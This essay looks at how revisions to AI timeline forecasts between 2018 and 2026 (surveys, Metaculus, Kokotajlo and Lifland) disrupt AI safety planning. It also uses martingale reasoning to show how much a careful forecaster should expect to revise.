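# Changing AI timelines as a planning risk for AI safety strategy

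## AI timelines and how plans come to depend on them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, use timelines to decide which research to fund, which laws to press for and which careers to start. Forecasters moved many timelines earlier by years or decades between 2020 and 2025, then moved some later, and in 2026 moved them earlier again. This raises the question of whether the changes themselves damage safety plans, even while nobody can tell which forecast was right.

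Suppose that at the start of 2027 a funder can pay for either a two-year technical project to build better tests of AI models or a ten-year programme to train safety researchers and place them in universities and government. The forecast the funder trusts has its midpoint in 2045, meaning that advanced AI is as likely as not to exist by then. The programme would finish at the end of 2036, about eight years before that, so the funder chooses it. Eighteen months later, the same forecasters move their midpoint to 2035. The first students are partway through their doctorates, and the programme is now due to end after the midpoint. The funder can stop and lose most of the money spent so far, or carry on and perhaps finish too late. Another revision could make either choice look foolish. A change this large is realistic. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues,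 2024) reports that AI researchers' combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved thirteen years earlier between surveys in 2022 and 2023.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

"Advanced AI" is too vague to plan around, so forecasters have to pick a threshold. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord picks transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because most plans ought to produce results before it is reached, since the upheaval is likely to disrupt any that mature later.

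The more familiar term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Ord compares it to a cloud around a mountain, which hikers can see clearly from the valley but whose edge they cannot find once they are inside it. By September 2026 this vagueness had become a practical problem. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Different readers could therefore count an undefined forecast of "AGI by 2030"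 as already fulfilled or as badly premature.

Many forecasters therefore name a narrower milestone and define it. Three of these milestones recur in the literature on timelines:

- High-level machine intelligence, in the surveys by Grace and colleagues: unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- The Automated Coder, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026): an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
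- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, from the same forecasting group: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The thresholds differ partly because people want them for different purposes, and partly because survey designers have kept adjusting them. Forecasters interested in AI speeding up its own development care about coding, for example, while those interested in wages care about occupations. Müller and Bostrom's mid-2010s survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) kept the name "high-level machine intelligence" but deliberately raised the bar, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked most of its respondents about "human-level machine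 intelligence", which meant doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Differences between the surveys' forecasts therefore partly reflect these changes in definition.

Small changes in how a question is asked can shift AI forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Others were asked about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines could do every task better and more cheaply. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance for every task by 2047, but for every occupation only by 2116. The researchers could not explain the gap of about seventy years, which is surprising because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks. They also found that respondents who named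 a year for each of several probabilities put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away.

In 2026, the median forecasts for the two AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus were September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI, which is defined more strictly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, even the stricter definition is poorly suited to planning. It requires robotic skill, which an AI would not need to transform research or remote work, and it omits the ability to carry out long projects or reach new scientific insights.

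The right threshold for a planner to use depends on the plan, though a given plan usually has one. A scheme to train programmers for safety work becomes much less useful when the Automated Coder arrives, while an effort to build trust between governments might still matter for some time after that.

### One forecast, several dates

After defining the milestone, forecasters still have to estimate when it will arrive, and a single date can mislead. A careful forecaster gives a forecast distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible arrival date. A point estimate is one date that represents the whole distribution, and there are several ways to choose it.

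Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, has published a probability distribution for when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's Forethought essay reproduces it. The distribution is right-skewed, with a steep rise to a peak in 2028 and a slow decline over a long tail of later dates. Although 2028 is the mode, or single most likely year, Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then. The median, the date with half the probability on either side, is 2030. Summarizing the forecast as "2030" is correct, but it leaves out the earlier peak and the width of the distribution, which places a tenth of the probability by 2027 and at least a tenth beyond 2050.

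The mean is the average of all the possible dates, each weighted by its probability, and it behaves differently again. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. Let 2028, 2031 and 2035 stand for the first three blocks, and suppose that the late arrivals average out at 2050. Then the mean is roughly

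0.28 × 2028 + 0.35 × 2031 + 0.13 × 2035 + 0.24 × 2050 ≈ 2035.

If the late arrivals average 2070 instead, the mean becomes 2040, while the mode and median stay the same. If there is some chance that the AI never arrives, there is no mean to calculate, which is one good reason to quote medians.

Medians also need careful reading, because they can be conditional. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a headline date of 2050, but this median assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median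 expert gave that an 80% chance. The date with even odds overall is therefore the point where the cumulative conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). The panel's 75% point is 2065, so the overall median falls between 2050 and 2065, if the panel's answers can be treated as a single distribution.

Confusing different summary statistics, such as the mode and the median, can make a forecast appear to have been revised when it wasn't, or exaggerate a real revision. When the writing of *AI 2027* began, its pace was close to Kokotajlo's median, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, his median had moved to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still the mode and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, partly because changing it would have been annoying. Several newspapers then compared the old mode with new medians and reported the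 difference as a change of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the like-for-like comparison, in which Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Measuring from 2027 instead overstates the change since publication by a year.

### Lead time, and the date inside a plan

A forecast matters to a plan because work takes time to have an effect. This delay, measured from the start of the work, is its lead time. Ord puts the lead time of a book at about five years, counting the planning, the book deal, the writing, the wait for the publisher and a year or more for readers to act on it. Ord also gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A book begun now therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no risk of being too late. More generally,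 if work is useful only when it takes effect before transformative AI arrives, its expected value falls by a fraction equal to the probability that transformative AI arrives within the lead time.

Much ordinary safety work takes longer than a book. A doctorate takes several years, and the graduate may need several more before leading a project that makes a difference. A law has to be drafted and passed, and then companies need time to comply and regulators need time to hire. An evaluation body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities needs a budget, skilled staff and access to the models before it can produce useful results. New research fields take even longer to develop. Ord remembers being baffled by the phrase "AI governance" about ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe used it while trying to found the field. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek them out.

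The estimated value of the funder's ten-year programme depends heavily on which forecast the funder uses. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives separate forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's 10%, 50% and 90% points are January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's are June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore implies a more than 90% chance that the Automated Coder will have arrived by the end of 2036, when the programme finishes, while Lifland's implies a chance between 50% and 90%. The two-year project, which ends in December 2028, has better than even odds of finishing before the Automated Coder arrives on Lifland's forecast, but worse than even odds on Kokotajlo's. This comparison understates the programme's value, since some of its students would be useful well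 before the tenth year, and safety researchers may still have work to do once AI writes all the code. Even so, two people who work on the same model and agree on the definition can have reason to fund different things.

Plans often depend on when transformative AI will arrive, even if they don't mention a date. Funding a fellowship that will produce nothing usable for eight years is a bet that the important events are more than eight years away. A minister who waits for better evidence is also assuming there is time to wait, while an advocate who tailors every proposal to the people now in office is assuming that the important events will come soon. Ord's most telling example is American export controls on AI chips. The controls can slow China's AI industry in the near term, but they also give China a reason to build its own chips. According to Ord, officials considered that danger when they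 drafted the rules, but they were thinking about shorter timelines. If transformative AI comes in 2035, China will have had thirteen years to get good at making chips, and the policy may have backfired.

The labels "short" and "long" make such assumptions harder to spot because their meaning has changed. Ord cites an essay on this by the policy researcher Helen Toner. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines typically meant ten to twenty years and concluded that work should start at once, since preparation might take that long. Many people with *long* timelines now expect ten to twenty years. A 2019 strategy document that recommends a course of action "on short timelines" may therefore describe a programme that someone with short timelines today would reject as far too slow.

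### Being unsure, being wrong and changing one's mind

A plan that depends on a date can fail because the date is uncertain, because the forecast is wrong, or because the forecast changes, and these risks are easy to confuse. Lifland's distribution for the Automated Coder has more than forty years between its 10% and 90% points, and that uncertainty would remain even if Lifland never changed the forecast again. Forecast error, by contrast, can be measured only after the event. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

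A revision is a change in a forecast over time, and it need not involve any error. Someone who gives even odds of AGI by 2030 and sees little progress by 2029 should move the date back, but the original odds may have been sensible. A forecaster can also be badly wrong for years and never revise. Revisions, unlike steady uncertainty, can disrupt a plan that is already under way. The funder in the opening case could have allowed for a wide range of dates at the outset, but the range itself moved eighteen months later, when students were enrolled and money had been spent. The volatility of a timeline, meaning the size and frequency of such moves, is therefore separate from the width of the distribution, and a planner needs some idea of both.

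Forecasts are also revised for different reasons, which do not all deserve the same response. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates for the Automated Coder forward largely because of new evidence that AI systems were improving at programming faster than they had expected. A few months earlier, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because it assumed smaller speed-ups to AI research before coding is fully automated. That revision came from a change in the forecasters' reasoning, and a funder might fairly wait to see whether it held up. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also decided that its dates would from then on assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no allowance for governments slowing it down. Some of the forecasters had already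 been assuming this, although the published material had implied the opposite. A planner who expects regulation to slow progress would have to add time to the new dates, and could not measure how far opinion had moved just by subtracting an older forecast from a newer one.

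## How far the forecasts have moved, 2018 to 2026

In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus thought AGI was about fifty years away. 80,000 Hours reports that by December 2024, their median for the stricter of the site's two AGI questions was 2031, based on more than 1,000 responses. About four years of the drop in remaining time came from the passage of time, but the forecast date itself moved about 39 years earlier, from around 2070 to 2031. The 2026 median of November 2030 is close to the December 2024 figure, though the median may have moved considerably in between.

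### Surveys of researchers and superforecasters

AI researchers gave later dates at the start and still do. Grace and colleagues surveyed 738 of them in 2022, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put almost the same questions to 2,778 in October 2023. Between the two surveys, the combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The 10% dates in the 2023 survey were much earlier, 2027 for high-level machine intelligence and 2037 for full automation of labour, and they are more relevant than the 50% dates to anyone planning for an early arrival.

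The researchers' forecasts for smaller milestones suggest that they moved in the right direction but not far enough. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027, and a year later they said 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could perhaps already do it in 2023 and certainly could by 2024.

A thirteen-year revision is also no bigger than the effect of wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, estimates that wording shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. This would ruin a comparison between two differently worded surveys, but Grace and colleagues kept nearly all their wording, so most of the effect should cancel out. The change between 2022 and 2023 is therefore probably more trustworthy than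 the date forecast in either survey. Those dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Analysts have to fit a probability curve to each person's few answers and then combine thousands of curves into one, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024).

Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement strengthens the signal, as they suggest, but only up to a point, because the methods they treat as independent share much of their evidence. Survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters all saw ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, and a single surprise can shift every series at once.

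Superforecasters were slower to change their forecasts. In a 2022 study, 33 of them gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048, using Metaculus's definition. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. This was considerably earlier than the team's forecast from the year before. According to 80,000 Hours, the 33 lacked expertise in AI and had made predictions about the growth of training compute that soon proved false. But Samotsvety's members were already interested in AI, so the team may have attracted people who already expected AGI soon.

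### Two forecasters, year by year

Surveys and crowd forecasts draw on different people over time, so following individuals is a better way to see how people change their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have left an unusually full record of their forecasts. The table gives their median dates for AGI, defined here as Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The AI Futures Project compiled the figures up to January 2026. The last row subtracts about a year and a half, the shift the project announced in April.

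| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | no record |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
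| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The earliest entries are less certain than they look. Kokotajlo published no median in 2018. The surviving record is a Metaculus entry giving a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and the AI Futures Project guesses that this "maybe means something like" a median of 2070. The figure for early 2020 is a similar guess from a 40% chance. In November 2020 Kokotajlo was talking about a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome, and which could come before AGI. The twenty-year drop within 2020 therefore reflects a change in the event being forecast as well as a change of mind.

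Kokotajlo's very large revisions were over by the end of 2020. The median came forward another three years by December 2022, stayed at 2027 for two years and then moved back to 2030 during 2025. From December 2022 to the end of 2025, it therefore showed none of the shortening that the usual account of the period describes. Lifland's median came forward by 29 years in five steps between 2021 and April 2025, then went back four years in seven months. The two medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025, with almost all of the narrowing due to Lifland's revisions.

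The Automated Coder milestone gives the clearest comparison for 2026. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 in January to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. Brendan Halstead, who joined them in August, gave January 2029. Lifland and colleagues described the August change as slight, and it was smaller than April's. Still, Kokotajlo's median moved about two years earlier in less than eight months, and those months also reduced the time remaining by more than half a year.

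### Where the dates are still late

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI later than the AI Futures Project does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the institute recruited 339 experts, alongside superforecasters, and began surveying them in June 2025. The panellists put real effort into the surveys, spending a median of 44 minutes on each in the first three rounds. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median date in the spring of 2026 was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039.

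The institute had never asked the AGI question before, so these late dates do not show whether the panel's forecasts had moved. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it did ask panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity counts as an 8 and agriculture as a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

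Superforecasters' estimates can be roughly compared over a longer period. The 2026 group gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive this century and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2047. Together, these imply about a 40% chance by 2047, compared with the 25% chance by about 2048 that the earlier group gave in 2022. The people and the definitions differ, so the comparison shows little more than the direction of the change.

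The claim that timelines came forward by "a decade or more" is therefore true of only some forecasters. It is true of Metaculus since 2020, published AI researchers between 2022 and 2023, and Lifland since 2021. It is true of Kokotajlo only if the count begins before November 2020. Nobody can say whether it is true of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. It could hardly be true of the heads of AI companies, who by January 2025 were already predicting AGI in two to five years, too soon for their forecasts to come forward by a decade.

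### Why the dates moved

Some forecasters revised their dates in direct response to new evidence. Lifland moved from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022 after AI models did far better than expected on MATH, a mathematics test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Evidence also drove part of the move to later dates in 2025, even though AI progress was speeding up. That evidence concerned time horizons, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. This was still much slower than a possibility Greenblatt had taken seriously, that models would manage eight-hour tasks by August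 2025. After discussing this with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo moved the median to the end of 2029.

The April 2026 revision drew on both evidence and judgement. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mainly because newly tested models had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo also reduced the requirement for the Automated Coder from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate. This second change was a judgement, prompted by how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 seemed.

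A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much each change matters. Start from an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, the figure for April 2026, and count a working year as 2,000 hours. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed:

- Old assumptions: log₂(6,000 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 12.0 doublings at 5.5 months each, or about 66 months.
- New assumptions: log₂(2,000 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 10.4 doublings at 4 months each, or about 42 months.

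In the simple version, the date moves 24 months earlier. About 18 of those months come from the faster doubling and six, a quarter of the revision, from the lower threshold. The forecasters' own model lets growth speed up as AI takes over research, so its dates are earlier and moved less, by about a year and a half.

Corrections to models also moved the dates in 2025. Lifland's forecast went from 2031 to 2033 that July, after Lifland corrected errors in the group's timelines model and saw evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Early results from a replacement model then pushed the median to 2035. Lifland never simply adopted a model's output, so a planner who copied dates from the model's website would not have been using Lifland's forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder in January 2026 was a year and a half later than the model's,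 to allow for what the model might be missing. Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out automated hardware research.

A new forecasting method does not always move the date much. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two ways of forecasting the Automated Coder, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI's help. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after a correction, would give about November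 2027. The full model gave similar dates whether the forecasters used time horizons, uplift or revenue. This agreement is encouraging, as they said, but the same people chose the inputs for all three.

The same update also changed the question to assume that nobody slows AI down. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, so the older series mixes answers to two different questions, and it is hard to tell how much of the August movement came from changing the question.

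The thirteen-year shift in the 2023 survey could partly reflect a change in who was answering. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers invited researchers who had published at six venues, up from two. However, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 within the same year could explain most of a jump that large. Besides evidence, the people around forecasters can also influence their timelines. Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 and later could not remember exactly why, but thought it was partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Few forecasters admit to this, but others are probably affected too.

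### The end of 2026

The biggest revision of 2026 came in November, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's main estimate was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In their August forecasts, made less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

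They responded with new dates for a further milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. At the start of the year, Lifland's median for that had been 2035.

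Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind this. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and were unsure why their earlier model had been wrong. Their alternative calculations gave mostly similar dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher, between February 2027 and mid-2028. But several of these calculations extrapolate from recent progress at one company, and some rely on its employees' reports of how much AI helps them.

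The trend in time horizons rests on more public evidence. When METR first published it in March 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that they were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Horizons grow tenfold in a year at the new rate, compared with a little more than threefold at the old one.

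Those figures are more reliable for how fast time horizons are growing than for how long they are. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR acknowledged in January that only five of its 31 longest tasks had measured human times, with the rest estimated. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole analysis. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A forecast that extends the trend is therefore better supported than one that depends on a model having reached exactly 27 hours.

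The trend is also most informative about work that a computer can check. In METR's November tests, the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends heavily on that kind of judgement, forecasts based on the coding trend will predict Top-Expert-Dominating AI too early.

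Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, and some forecasts looked too low within weeks. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR measured one at 3 hours and 6 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses a forecast, made at the start of the year, that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by December. A month later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, up from about five for the previous best model, which made that forecast look too low. It may not have been, because the 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the forecast, although METR had by then moved to a harder set of tasks.

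Todd scored a wider range of forecasts. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% a year before that date. The researchers made the largest error. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

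Todd traces the early misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend held. Todd also misread benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, though Todd's guess of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

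## How much revision a careful forecaster should expect

Even a forecaster who reasons perfectly has to revise, sometimes by a decade, and probability theory gives a way to calculate how much revision to expect. Sarma and colleagues describe expert forecasts of AGI shifting from mid-century towards the near term within five years. That shift doesn't by itself show that the forecasters were doing something wrong, either before it or during it.

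### Today's forecast as the average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035, and will raise that estimate to 55% if the next AI model passes an important test or lower it to 30% if the model fails. These estimates are consistent only if the forecaster thinks the model has a 40% chance of passing, because 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 30% = 40%. If a pass were more likely than that, the weighted average of the two future estimates would be above 40%, and the forecaster would already have reason to raise today's estimate.

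Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If pₜ is today's probability and pₜ₊₁ is tomorrow's, then

pₜ = E[pₜ₊₁ | everything known today]

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all the possibilities weighted by how likely each one is. The rule also applies to whole forecast distributions. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, proved that if a series of forecasts of the same event is calibrated, so that its probabilities match how often things really happen, then the entire distribution is a martingale. The probability of arrival by any fixed year is then a martingale too, and so is the mean date.

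The average revision a forecaster expects must therefore be zero, but the individual revisions can still be large.

### Why a wide forecast has to move

The likely size of the revisions depends on how uncertain the forecast is and how much of that uncertainty new evidence will remove. The connection is the law of total variance, a standard result that appears in textbooks such as *Loss Data Analytics* (2018). Let T be the arrival date and I the information that will come in over the next few years. Then

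Var(T) = E[Var(T | I)] + Var(E[T | I])

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The left side is today's uncertainty about the date. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that will remain, on average, after the information arrives. The last term is the variance of the future mean, which equals the average squared revision. The uncertainty a forecaster expects to lose must therefore equal the average squared revision, so someone who has a wide forecast and expects to learn a lot must also expect the estimated date to move.

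Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to AGI arriving in 4, 10 and 25 years. The mean is 12.7 years and the variance is 71, so the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 8.4 years. If the next few years of evidence will remove a third of the variance, the average squared revision to the mean is about 23.7. Its square root, the root-mean-square revision, is 4.9 years, which is a measure of typical size that gives extra weight to big moves. The forecaster should therefore expect to move the mean by about five years, even without having made any mistake.

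The mean also moves even when nothing seems to happen. Suppose year 4 passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The remaining probabilities are 4/7 for year 10 and 3/7 for year 25, so the mean rises from year 12.7 to year 16.4. After four years, the expected wait has shrunk only from 12.7 years to 12.4. The forecaster initially gave this outcome a 70% chance. In the other 30% of cases, AGI arrives in year 4 and the mean falls by 8.7 years. Weighted by probability, this fall and the 3.7-year rise cancel out.

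*Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) shows that successive revisions of an ideal forecast are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the original variance. This total is the same whether the evidence arrives all at once or gradually. Forecasters should expect many small revisions in a field where news arrives every month, and a few large ones in a field where a decisive result takes years.

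### Comparing movement with learning

This relationship provides a test of real forecasters. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives it for yes-or-no questions. The paper defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the person is certain. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence turns up.

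They illustrate this with two fair coins, tossed one after the other, and someone estimating the chance that both land heads. The estimate starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to zero and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Tails and heads are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. Uncertainty has to fall only on average, so the person can become less certain after a first head, when the estimate reaches 50%, the most uncertain a probability can be.

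Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Random errors from careless reporting would have had to be implausibly large to explain the excess. People who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a personal habit. By contrast, prices on a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount, once the economists removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

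An older study, Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), points to a different fault in forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. A good forecaster's revisions should be uncorrelated with earlier ones, but in 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as the ones before them. This suggests that these forecasters took in news too slowly, whereas the geopolitical forecasters moved their forecasts back and forth too much. A planner couldn't safely use either result to correct AI timelines, because nobody knows which group AI forecasters resemble.

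The test also needs probabilities, or at least some measure of spread. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a series of expected values alone can never show that a forecaster is irrational, because a perfect reasoner would very probably produce that same series in some situation. Their example is an expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the true value must be either 0 or 1, a perfect reasoner would be extremely unlikely to produce this series. But if the true value could be as high as ten billion or as low as minus ten billion, tiny changes in the chance of those extremes could cause every bounce.

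Small changes in the probability of extreme AI timelines can move the mean a lot. A forecaster who raises the probability that AGI takes a thousand years from 2% to 4% moves their mean about twenty years later by that change alone. An outsider who saw only the two means might think the forecaster had greatly changed their mind. To judge the movement, the outsider would also need the variance, because the expected squared movement in the mean equals the expected fall in variance.

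### The complaint about steady drift

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, has objected to the direction of the revisions more than their size. When Metaculus's forecast for a weak form of AGI changed, he complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and held that a sane person's beliefs should follow a random walk. If everyone knew that a share price was going to rise, they would buy now, and the price would already be higher. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who can tell which way the evidence will move their forecast should revise it immediately.

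*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, which quotes these remarks, objects that Yudkowsky had published no scored forecasts that could be compared with Metaculus's. That is a fair point about who has earned the right to boast, but it does not affect the argument about drift.

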